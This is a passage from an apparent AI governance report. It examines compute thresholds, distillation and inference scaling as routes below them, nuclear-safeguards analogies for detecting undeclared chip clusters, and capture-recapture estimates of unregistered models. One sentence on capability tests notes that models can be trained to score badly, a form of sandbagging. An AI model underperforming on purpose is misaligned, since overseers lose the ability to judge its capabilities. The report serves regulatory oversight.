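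It may also be wrong to describe algorithmic progress with a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more at larger training scales. If this holds more generally, developers with little compute gain less from new methods than the average rate implies, and progress could slow if training runs stopped growing. In either case, it would take longer for a given capability to become achievable with compute below a threshold.

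The first model with a new dangerous capability will usually come from a developer near the frontier, and so will be above the threshold. Models below the threshold with the same capability come later, from developers using better methods. At the central rates, this gives a regulator that watches the frontier perhaps one to two years to lower the threshold or prepare for the capability to spread.

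Lowering the threshold to keep pace with efficiency gains would bring in many more models. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the EU would have to move from 10^25 to about 10^24 in 2.1 years to keep covering that capability. If Kumar and Manning's pattern holds, each tenfold reduction adds as many notable models as the tenfold band above it, plus the smaller models that the database misses. Heim and Koessler therefore think efficiency gains could justify lowering a threshold to keep covering the same capability, or raising it to spare the many small developers who can now reach it. They also treat the efficiency rate as an upper limit on how fast to lower the threshold, since society may learn to cope with a capability in the meantime. *The Closing Window* argues that developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to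 monitor, at which point no compute threshold would help.

### Distillation and computation at the time of use

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model acquires much of the larger model's ability without repeating the larger model's training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways a developer can get comparable capability for substantially less compute and perhaps stay below a threshold. The EU's counting rules leave this route largely open, as the previous section described.

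The efficiency rates above do not include this shortcut. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data because some of the compute behind such a model is used outside its own training run. The warning period of one to two years therefore applies to developers who work from scratch. A developer with access to a frontier model's outputs might follow much sooner.

Users can also raise a model's performance after training by giving it more computation for each task. The model can reason at greater length, or make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a computer system in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, with no increase in training compute. Repeated attempts help most where success is easy to recognise, as it often is in hacking, and less where someone has to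 judge which of 50 plausible answers is right.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra computation at the time of use could raise a model trained below a threshold to the level of those above it, and so undermine training thresholds. It also notes that gains tend to level off and that getting past the plateau takes substantial research, so giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual computation might waste most of it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough computation at the time of use. It cites no experiment for those numbers, so the size of the effect remains unclear, though its direction is clear.

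A regulator also cannot simply add this computation to the training total, because the amount depends on what each user does. The same model could exceed the threshold for one customer but not another.

### Is compute still a good enough filter?

Heim and Koessler made the main case for compute thresholds in 2024. In their account, training compute correlates with how well a model predicts its data, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk. None of these correlations is tight, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter. It would determine which models developers must report and test, and the test results would determine most of the safety measures. They prefer compute for this job mainly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model, and a developer using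 the same methods can't reduce it without getting a weaker model.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed number. She points out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and that some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, already grow with size in models far below those levels. (Hooker then led Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that develops models, as Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* mentions.)

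Her most striking evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. But BLOOM is older, and parameter count alone does not determine training compute, because a small model can train on a lot of data. The comparison is good evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but weaker evidence against Heim and Koessler's claim that more compute means more capability among models built with similar methods.

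They disagree more about how much error a first filter can tolerate than about how good a proxy compute is. Later tests can clear harmless models above the threshold, but they aren't applied to dangerous models below it. Heim and Koessler's defence therefore depends on the regulator's willingness to move the threshold or to add models that fall below it.

Events since 2024 fit Hooker's view that the relationship can change quickly better than Heim and Koessler's expectation that any weakening would be gradual. Late that year developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Ho and colleagues found that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and that progress had nearly doubled in speed, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year on their scale. The timing and size of this acceleration are uncertain, because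 they date it to about April 2024, somewhat before the first reasoning models, and their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

Other evidence supports Heim and Koessler. In the same data, capability still rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute. And when both papers appeared, no known model had passed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so Hooker could describe it as a precaution against models that did not yet exist. In February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above the threshold.

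In September 2026, Ansari described an emerging view in the literature that training-compute thresholds remain useful for a first screening but cannot be a regime on their own. That is Heim and Koessler's conclusion, reached largely for Hooker's reasons. Ansari adds that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, but Heim and Koessler never claimed that it did. In practice, the second stage matters more than it did in 2024, and so do ways of finding models that the first screening misses.

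### What the alternatives would miss

A *relative threshold* rises with the largest training run, so it can stop covering models with older dangerous capabilities. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's median scenario, a threshold at a tenth of that run also rises 4.6-fold. Over the same year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of three to six. A year from now, a developer could therefore match a model that only just qualifies today with between a fourteenth and a twenty-eighth of the compute at the new threshold. This makes a relative threshold suitable for a regulator worried about capabilities nobody has seen before, but not for one worried about a known capability spreading. One exceptionally large run could also raise the threshold above every rival's model.

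Hooker recommends a threshold that would adjust automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, using an index of several measures instead of compute alone. The index might catch a small but capable model. But the percentile depends on how many models the regulator knows of. The top 5% is 5 models if the regulator knows of 100 and 50 if it knows of 1,000, so a regulator that learned of many more small models would have to cover more large ones, even though none had become more dangerous.

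A *developer-based threshold* attaches duties to companies, for instance by revenue or total spending on AI research. Depending on how the law defines those duties, it could cover everything a large developer makes, including distilled models and models that are never released. It would miss small developers, whom efficiency gains help most. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and experiments. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls tenfold in 2.1 years. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubles in about the same time, so the final training run would then cost about $3.5 million. California's revenue test of $500 million would exempt many companies that could afford that.

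A *capability-based threshold* applies to any model that scores above a set level on a test, however the developer achieved it. It handles efficiency gains, distillation and extra computation better than any other kind of threshold, provided that testers use the model as skilfully as its eventual users will. It would miss capabilities that have no test and models that their developers have trained to score badly. It also applies too late to require security during a training run, and someone must choose which models to test. Heim and Koessler would use compute to choose them, so capable models below the compute threshold would again be missed.

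They also considered *effective compute*, which adjusts a model's training compute for improvements in method. In principle, a threshold set in effective compute would not go out of date. They advised regulators against it because there was no agreed way to measure it, and the wide range in Ho and colleagues' later estimates supports their concern. If one regulator assumed that methods improve threefold each year and another assumed sixfold, their figures for the same model would differ by a factor of eight after three years.

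These thresholds work better together because they miss different models. A compute threshold would catch a new company's first large training run, and a developer-based rule would catch an established company's small models. Neither would catch a small company that distils a frontier model for a few million dollars. A capability test would catch that company's model only if someone already knew it existed.

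## Numerical targets for completeness

A threshold determines which models or chips a regime should cover, and a completeness target sets how many of those it may miss. None of the AI laws described earlier has such a target, but other fields have used them for decades, in three forms. Cancer registries aim to record a minimum share of the cases they expect. Nuclear inspectors aim for a minimum probability of detecting a violation of a given size within a given time. Polio surveillance uses an indicator that shows whether the search is working, even in a country without polio.

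Each form of numerical target depends on outside knowledge. A share requires a total to measure against, a detection probability requires a decision about how large a violation must be to matter, and an indicator requires something harmless that a working search will find at a known rate.

### Cancer registries: a share of expected cases

The North American Association of Central Cancer Registries certifies registries as gold or silver. A registry must have recorded at least 95% of expected cases for gold and at least 90% for silver, and must also meet other standards.

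The expected number comes from deaths, which civil authorities record whether or not a cancer registry knew of the patient. Statisticians take the ratio of new cases to deaths in areas with reliable registration and apply it elsewhere:

*expected cases = deaths in the registry's area × (new cases ÷ deaths in the reference areas)*

They do this separately for different cancers and population groups, because some cancers are fatal far more often than others. Suppose the reference areas have 2.5 new cases for every death. A registry whose area has 4,000 cancer deaths should have about 10,000 new cases. If it recorded 9,300, it is 93% complete and earns silver.

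The accuracy of the result depends on the ratio. If better treatment in that area means there are really 2.7 cases for every death, the true total is 10,800 and the registry is 86% complete, which is below the silver level. The method works because such ratios differ only moderately between places and change slowly.

A cancer registry can also tolerate some missing cases because it mainly produces statistics. Missing 5% of cases at random lowers the measured cancer rate by 5%, and researchers can allow for that. A score of 95% is less reassuring for a regime meant to detect a single secret AI project, because that project could be in the missing 5%.

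### Polio: an indicator that the search is working

A country may report no polio because it has none or because it isn't looking. To tell which, the World Health Organization asks countries to report every child under 15 who develops sudden, limp paralysis, whatever the cause. Other illnesses, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, cause some of this paralysis everywhere, so a country that is looking should find cases even without polio. The standard is at least one non-polio case a year for every 100,000 children under 15, and health authorities set a higher rate where the risk of polio is greater.

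A country with 10 million children under 15 should therefore find at least 100 such cases a year. Its report of no polio is credible if it finds 120 cases and laboratory tests rule out polio in all of them, but much less so if it finds only 30. A second standard calls for adequate stool samples from at least 80% of the cases, so that the laboratory can test them.

This target doesn't require anyone to know how many polio cases exist. However, a good national rate can hide a province where nobody reports anything. The indicator shows that the system can find paralysed children, but it doesn't show that the system finds every infection, because only a small fraction of polio infections cause paralysis.

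### Nuclear safeguards: a probability of detection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes to verify that states aren't using them to make weapons. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration. The inspectors' targets combine an amount, a time and a probability.

The amount is the *significant quantity*, roughly the smallest amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which needs further processing. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing, so they exceed the minimum needed for a chain reaction.

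The time depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal bomb components. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA set corresponding detection goals of 1 month for fresh material that could go directly into a weapon, 3 months for such material in spent fuel, and 1 year for the rest.

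For checks on declared stocks, the same glossary gave standard detection probabilities of 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"). With the strictest values for quantity, time and probability, inspectors would have a 90% chance of noticing within a month that 8 kg of plutonium had gone missing. The time allowed matters as much as the probability, because a check with a 20% chance of success, repeated every month, has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in a year if the checks are independent (1 − 0.8^12).

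Physics helps to set the amount, but it can't determine how high the probability should be. In the early 1980s the IAEA explained that its detection goals reflected policy as well as technical factors, and that inspectors had to make detection likely enough to deter a state and to reassure its neighbours. A simple model shows why this is hard to turn into a number. Suppose a state gains *G* if it cheats successfully and loses *C* if inspectors catch it. Cheating doesn't pay if

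*detection probability > G ÷ (G + C)*

If the gain and the loss are equal, a detection probability just above 50% is enough to deter a state. If the gain is ten times the loss, the probability must exceed about 91%. The IAEA acknowledged that it could not know how a state perceived the risk or what penalties other countries would impose.

### How practical limits weaken a target

One month is about three times as long as the 7 to 10 days a state would need to convert plutonium metal. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a US policy group, therefore concludes that timely detection of such a diversion is not possible (NPEC, 2025). It concludes the same about fresh fuel that mixes plutonium and uranium, for which its commissioned estimate of the conversion time is 7 to 10 days, compared with the IAEA's one to three weeks.

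The IAEA earlier gave a practical reason for its timing. A full inventory requires stopping the plant and cleaning out the equipment, which often takes longer than 7 to 10 days, so inventories at that interval would end production. Between full inventories, inspectors use partial inventories, cameras and seals. The conversion times also assume that the state has already built its secret facilities and tested the rest of the bomb. A less prepared state would need longer, but NPEC's criticism holds for a state that has made those preparations.

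Measurement error also weakens the target amount. In the early 1980s, the uncertainty at plants handling powders, liquids and gases was about 1% of the material measured. At a plant with 1,000 kg of plutonium, that would be 10 kg, more than one significant quantity. At a few plants with low-enriched uranium, the IAEA accepted an inspection goal of up to five significant quantities. It argued that a state would still have to enrich the uranium or put it through a reactor, giving inspectors another chance to detect the diversion.

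A state could also take less than one significant quantity from each of many plants. The IAEA considered this unlikely because so many people would have to take part, and thought that guarding against it would require more inspection than states would accept.

### What Iraq showed about completeness

The 90% figure applied to material that a state had declared. In the early 1980s, the IAEA said it had no method for calculating the overall detection probability even at a single declared plant when cameras and seals supplemented the material accounts. It had no comparable figure for undeclared plants.

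The IAEA's record looked excellent at the time. It had found no diversion in twenty years, and for 1982 it relied on almost 1,700 inspections at about 500 facilities. Each year it concluded that all *safeguarded* material remained in peaceful use or was otherwise accounted for. That conclusion was about correctness, and more inspections of the same facilities could not have established completeness.

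After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had a large secret weapons programme. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report for the US Congress, part of the programme was near the research sites inspectors were already visiting. A year later, IAEA investigations revealed that North Korea was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced.

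The response took six years. According to a timeline by the U.S. Department of Energy (2021), the IAEA started a programme in 1993 to strengthen inspections, and its board reaffirmed in 1995 that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations. The Model Additional Protocol followed in 1997. States that adopt it must declare more, including their uranium mines, and give inspectors access to more places. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the protocol also makes it politically much easier for inspectors to investigate a suspicious site, often after a tip from a national intelligence agency.

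For a state with both agreements, the IAEA can now draw a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. To do so, it must evaluate all the available information and find no indication of undeclared material or activity. The IAEA attaches no percentage to this conclusion and describes its assurances as credible but not absolute. Its inspection plan for each state, an internal document, can still require a given probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period.

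Baker finds that this stronger system has had no known major failure, whereas the older one repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. The stronger system may have had unknown failures, since a weapons programme that inspectors missed and nobody else exposed would not appear in the record. The older system's failures did eventually come to light, however, and Baker finds that every programme it missed was either discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

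### Thresholds in AI treaty proposals

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed numbers for AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans at every cognitive task) likely to cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and the use of more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP would require approval and monitoring.

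These limits are far below those in current law. The draft's monitoring threshold is a thousandth of the EU's and a ten-thousandth of California's. Its ban on larger training runs would have stopped DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The EU and California want to supervise the most advanced models, whereas Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building more advanced ones. They set a low limit because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous.

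Under the draft's separate rules for hardware, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The 16-chip limit comes from the training thresholds. Assuming fast low-precision arithmetic and chips that reach half their rated speed, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. An undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore train a small model, but would take impractically long to train a banned model.

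The same assumptions give an AI counterpart to the IAEA's conversion times. The table extends Scher and colleagues' calculation to larger clusters and lists the results alongside how hard they think each cluster would be to find.

| Undeclared cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | Very likely difficult |
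| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | Easy |

Clusters of roughly 100 to 1,000 chips seem to be the weak point. They can finish a banned run in twelve days to four months, and nobody is sure a search would find them. A later section covers the physical limits on such searches.

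The draft has deadlines for declarations, but its articles on training and on chip clusters set no target for the probability of finding an undeclared cluster or for how quickly it should be found. The periods of 120, 90 and 14 days all concern governments that comply. In IAEA terms, the draft sets a significant quantity but no detection goal. Negotiators could add a detection goal, since Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study and leave much of the detail to later annexes.

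In a phased version of the proposal, countries would declare clusters above 100,000 chips within 10 days and those above 10,000 within the following 30 days. This would match the declaration requirement to what intelligence agencies can check at each stage, but it would also give a cheating government more time to hide smaller clusters.

Baker's example of an AI treaty is less specific. A training run above "some high threshold" of compute would need approval from an independent auditor, and the threshold would ideally fall as methods improve. He says that states must be able to catch violators quickly and reliably, which corresponds to the IAEA's detection time and probability but without numbers. The laws in the EU, California and New York don't set a probability or time for detecting a developer that fails to report.

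### No equivalent of 8 kilograms

A significant quantity is based on the minimum amount of plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a bomb physically needs. The IAEA used the same values, 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for highly enriched uranium, in the early 1980s and in its 2022 glossary. Inspectors who track these materials are tracking something every nuclear weapons programme needs. Obtaining them is also the hardest step in making a bomb, according to Baker, and they are rare and radioactive.

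Training compute is the nearest equivalent in AI, but efficiency gains keep reducing the amount needed. If the amount of plutonium needed for a weapon fell threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use for training compute, the significant quantity would drop from 8 kg to 2.7 kg in one year and to 0.9 kg in two. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to fewer than two after the second. Eventually it would cover ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think nobody should.

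The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes training more efficient. This is its most controversial provision, and the need for a stable target helps to explain it. Without the ban, a fixed number of chips would soon be enough to train more capable models than when the treaty came into force. The ban itself would need monitoring, however. Scher and colleagues suggest interviews and protection for whistleblowers, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. These researchers would be a third population to cover, alongside models and chips, and the treaty's chip limits would be only as reliable as its coverage of them.

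There is also no agreed amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous. The threshold of 10^24 FLOP is a cautious guess, and people who expect danger to begin at 10^27 would accept a much less demanding search. Nuclear inspectors also argue about whether their 8 kg threshold is too high, but their estimates don't differ by a factor of a thousand.

### No stable expected rate

The cancer registries' method needs an independent total, and the nearest equivalent for AI models is a forecast. Kumar and Manning, whose forecast is described in the previous section, give a median of 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, with a 90% interval of 51 to 119. If a worldwide register then held 60 models, it would be 78% complete measured against the median, 50% against the upper figure and 118% against the lower. That range is too wide to determine whether the register should receive gold,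 silver or neither.

Better forecasts would narrow the range, but AI would still lack an equivalent of death certificates, which can reveal cancers that registries missed. A model can exist on a company's servers for years without generating any comparable document. Hardware may be the one population for which a percentage target makes sense, because manufacturers know roughly how many chips they make.

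A percentage can be misleading even for chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents and a regime monitors 99% of them. If someone brought the remaining 100,000 together, they could perform 10^24 operations in three hours and 10^26 in twelve days. If the world's stock grew tenfold and coverage stayed at 99%, so would the number of unmonitored chips. A hardware target should therefore limit the number of unmonitored chips, especially in any one place, as well as their share.

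AI has no natural counterpart to non-polio paralysis either, but a regulator could create one. It could ask a separate team to set up undeclared clusters of a few hundred chips each, then record how often and how quickly inspectors find them. If inspectors found 7 of 20 within 90 days, the measured detection rate for clusters of that kind would be 35%. A government trying to hide a cluster would take more care than a test team, so 35% would probably be an upper limit on the detection rate for real violations.

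### What a usable AI target would specify

A target for AI hardware could take the same form as the IAEA's. For example, a treaty might require a 90% chance of finding, within 90 days, any undeclared cluster of at least 1,000 H100-equivalents. This target is more specific than a promise of full coverage, but it leaves several choices open.

The most important detail is when the 90 days begin. A cluster of 1,000 chips can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, so a search that starts with the training run would usually be too late. Any cluster with more than about 130 chips could finish within the 90 days, so the deadline would be fast enough only for the smallest clusters, which are the hardest to find. For larger ones, the 90 days have to start earlier, when the chips leave the supply chain or when builders begin to install them. If a treaty permitted runs up to 10^25 FLOP, reaching the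 limit would take ten times as long, or four months with 1,000 chips.

The target also has to cover misuse at *declared* sites. Suppose inspectors can account for a declared data centre's work to within 1%, the same error as at the nuclear plants. In a facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 1% is the output of 1,000 chips, enough to complete a banned run in 12 days without being detected. Many clusters just below the limit could also work together, which is like taking a little plutonium from each of many plants. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by counting chips as one cluster if they share a building, have a fast enough connection or jointly perform a task.

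A separate probability for each route is more informative than an average. If inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting misuse at a declared site and a 20% chance of finding a secret one, a government that knows this will build a secret site. The chance of catching it is then 20%, however good the declared-site inspections are. Iraq exploited this weakness.

Inspectors can easily achieve a high detection probability if they may accuse anyone, so the target also needs a limit on false alarms. The IAEA usually sets this limit at 5% or less for its statistical checks. Suppose inspectors screen 1,000 buildings, two of which contain undeclared clusters, with a 90% detection probability and a 5% false alarm rate. On average, they would flag 1.8 of the buildings with clusters and about 50 buildings without one. The treaty would have to give them the right to visit every flagged building, because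 fewer than 4% of these would contain a cluster. In nuclear safeguards, follow-up checks remove most false alarms before they become accusations. Such checks would matter even more under the draft by Scher and colleagues, since a suspected violation could lead to sanctions or to efforts to disrupt the project.

Finally, the numerical targets need a revision procedure. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could change the compute thresholds or the cluster limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. This procedure is fast enough to keep up with improvements in training methods, but it lets either government block a stricter limit. Smaller clusters are also harder to find, so lowering the cluster limit would reduce the chance of finding each violation. Each change to the cluster limit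 would therefore require a new estimate of that chance.

A target for models would need different units. For the EU's register, it could require officials to identify 90% of unreported models above 10^25 FLOP within six months of release. The Commission could test this by checking how many of the models that later came to light, through press reports, research papers or developers' own corrections, it had already known about. It would learn little about models that never came to light, and the six-month deadline would not apply to models that developers never release.

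## Estimating how many models a list has missed

A regulator can compare its register with a list that someone else compiled, and use the overlap to estimate how many models are on neither. For models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the obvious choice is Epoch AI's list, which is compiled from public information.

### How Epoch AI finds large models

Epoch AI searched recent releases from leading developers, the top scorers on tests and leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It exhaustively reviewed recent releases from seven companies that it knew had enough hardware to train models at this scale (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance). It checked the other developers in its database more briefly.

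Epoch AI used the leaderboards mainly to find lesser-known developers. It looked for any language model that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models above the threshold: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. It searched Chinese leaderboards separately, using a lower cutoff based on models just under the threshold, such as Llama-3 70B. Searching leaderboards can only find models that someone has tested publicly.

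Epoch AI also runs an automated Google search every week to find new models for the wider database behind the list, and its staff add others by hand.

### Estimating compute that developers don't disclose

Finding a model is often easier than establishing how much compute its training used, because many developers don't publish the figure. Where it can, Epoch AI estimates the figure using the same two methods that the European Commission suggests to providers, one based on the model's design and the other on the hardware. According to *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, Epoch AI prefers the first method because the second usually requires assuming what share of their rated speed the chips reached. In large training runs, chips typically reach 30% to 50% of their rated speed.

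If a developer discloses neither the design nor the hardware, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose compute it knows. It then uses each curve to convert the unknown model's score into a compute estimate, and takes the median across the tests. Better training methods raise scores without more compute, so it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

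Epoch AI checked this method on models with known compute, leaving each model out of the fit before estimating its compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5. In two of the seven comparisons Epoch published, the estimate put the model on the wrong side of the threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its scores implied 1.5 × 10^25. A Llama 3 model used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 2 × 10^25. No model above the threshold was estimated to be below it, but seven comparisons are too few to show that the method tends to overestimate.

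Test scores can't be used to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because computation at the time of use also raises those scores. For these models, Epoch AI considered the developer's hardware and the model that the new one was probably built on. It listed GPT-4.1 on similar grounds, because that model outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. This kind of inference can fail. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor.

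Developers of image and video models rarely report scores on shared tests, so Epoch AI judged these models by the quality of their output, including surveys of users' preferences, and by their developers' resources. It found no image model above the threshold. Stable Diffusion 3 had used less than 10^23 FLOP, and by mid-2025 some of the best image models came from developers that probably couldn't afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. For video, Epoch used Meta's Movie Gen, which was just under the threshold, as a comparison. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 produced better video and came from companies with more computing power, so Epoch listed both, along with Veo 3. It also searched audio, biology and game-playing models and found none that were large enough.

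### The latest count

Epoch AI's list has 33 models, the latest from mid-2025. Epoch AI labels nine of the compute estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and 10 speculative, which means that the true figure could be about 31 times higher or lower. One entry, Inflection-2.5, depends on a judgement call. Its developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI raised this to 10^25 FLOP because the model outperformed Inflection-2, which had used 10^25 FLOP.

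Epoch AI names another 22 models that are probably below the threshold but that it can't confidently rule out. The count would rise to 55 if all 22 were above the threshold, or fall to 23 if all ten speculative entries were below it. Better information about already known models could therefore change the total a great deal. The same was true at a lower threshold in 2024, when *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You) identified 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might exceed it but lacked confirmed training details.

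The count is also out of date. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the coming months. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its database excludes models that developers have never revealed. According to *Inclusion*, another part of its documentation, the most prominent releases usually enter within days, but others can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models developed since 2018 and probably worse for specialised fields such as audio generation. This information doesn't show how many models are missing, and estimating that number requires comparing Epoch AI's list with a second list.

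### Estimating a total from two lists

Suppose researchers have a public list of 30 models above the threshold, and developers have notified a regulator of 24. If 20 models are on both lists, the lists together contain 30 + 24 − 20 = 34 different models.

The researchers found 20 of the 24 registered models, or 83%. If they were equally likely to find unregistered models, they found about 83% of all models, and their 30 models imply a total of 36. In symbols, if *A* and *B* are the lengths of the lists and *N* is the unknown total,

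*overlap ÷ B = A ÷ N*, so *N = (A × B) ÷ overlap* = (30 × 24) ÷ 20 = 36

Two models are therefore probably on neither list. The register contains 20 of the 30 models on the public list, so by the same calculation it covers an estimated 67% of the total.

This method is called *capture-recapture*, after its use with animals. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch are marked. *On the Versatility of Capture-Recapture Modeling* traces the formula to Laplace, who used it in 1786 to estimate the population of France.

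With short lists the formula tends to give totals that are too high, and with no overlap it gives no answer at all. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction:

*N = (A + 1) × (B + 1) ÷ (overlap + 1) − 1*

In the example, this gives (31 × 25) ÷ 21 − 1 = 35.9, almost the same as before. The correction matters more when the overlap is small. If lists of six and five models have one model in common, the simple formula gives 30 and Chapman's gives 20.

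Chance alone leaves some uncertainty in the estimate. For the lists of 30 and 24, a rough 95% range runs from 34, the number of models already seen, to 39. This range is narrow, but it assumes that the method's conditions hold.

### How the assumptions fail for AI models

The method assumes that being on one list does not change a model's chance of being on the other. It also assumes that both compilers count the same things correctly, and that every model has some chance of being on a list. The table shows what happens when these assumptions fail.

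| Problem | Effect on the overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| One compiler copies from the other | Too large | Too low |
| Famous models are on every list | Too large | Too low |
| The compilers search different places | Too small | Too high |
| The same model has a different name on each list | Too small | Too high |
| One list includes models below the threshold | None, but that list is too long | Too high |
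| Some models could not be on any list | None | Too low by the number of such models |

Copying between lists makes them look more complete than they are. Suppose there are 50 models, and a public list of 30 and a regulator's register of 24 were compiled independently. They would share about 14 models, and the formula would give the right total. If the regulator then added six models from the public list, the register would grow to 30, the overlap would rise to about 20, and the estimate would fall to about 44. If the regulator had copied its whole register from the public list, the estimate would be 30, which would imply that the public list was complete.

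AI lists are prone to this because compilers use whatever they can find. Epoch AI built its database partly from existing datasets of AI papers. Once the European Commission publishes its list of models with systemic risk, Epoch AI could add any models it lacked. The Commission would get a more useful estimate by comparing the two lists before it publishes its own.

Two lists can also be linked even if neither copies from the other. A developer that keeps its training compute secret from the public may be just as reluctant to notify a regulator. Its models would then tend to be missing from both lists, and the estimated total would be too low.

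Fame has the same effect, since anyone who lists large models will include GPT-4. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of crash reports that mention pregnancy, cites a 1995 review which found that the two assumptions that fail most often are that the sources are independent and that every case is equally easy to catch. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2015) describes how the second assumption fails in lists of homicides, which are more likely to include well-known victims killed in daylight, in cities and in front of witnesses.

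Suppose that 18 of the 20 shared models in the first example are this famous. Their presence on both lists doesn't indicate how well either list catches obscure models. Without them, the public list has 12 models, the register has six, and two are on both. The formula gives 12 × 6 ÷ 2 = 36 obscure models. Adding the 18 famous ones brings the total to 54, compared with the original estimate of 36. Chapman's correction gives a total of 47. Separating models by fame is therefore a sensible precaution, but it makes the estimate much less certain because the remaining overlap is small.

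Searching in different places causes the opposite error, an overestimate. If there are 20 American and 20 Chinese models, one compiler might find 18 of the American models and four of the Chinese ones, while another finds the reverse. Each list has 22 models, and the lists share about seven. The formula gives a total of 67, although only 40 exist. Comparing the lists separately for each country would fix this, because the formula would then give about 20 for each.

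Developers keep releasing models, so if the public list stops in mid-2025 and the register continues to the end of 2026, the newer models can only be on the register. The regulator should also restrict both lists to models released before a common date, and allow several months for obscure releases to appear on them.

No adjustment to the formula can account for models that had no chance of being on either list. Suppose some developers train large models, use them only inside the company and tell nobody. The public list still has 30 models and the register 24, with 20 on both. The estimate is 36 whether there are no secret models or 50, because the method infers the number of missing models from those on at least one list. It estimates only how many models could have been on a list. To learn about secret models, a regulator needs other evidence, such as records of chips and electricity use.

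### Using three or more lists

A third list can show whether the first two tend to catch the same models. Suppose cloud companies' records of large training runs identify 25 models above the threshold. The three lists together now hold 37.

| Public list | Register | Cloud records | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 16 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
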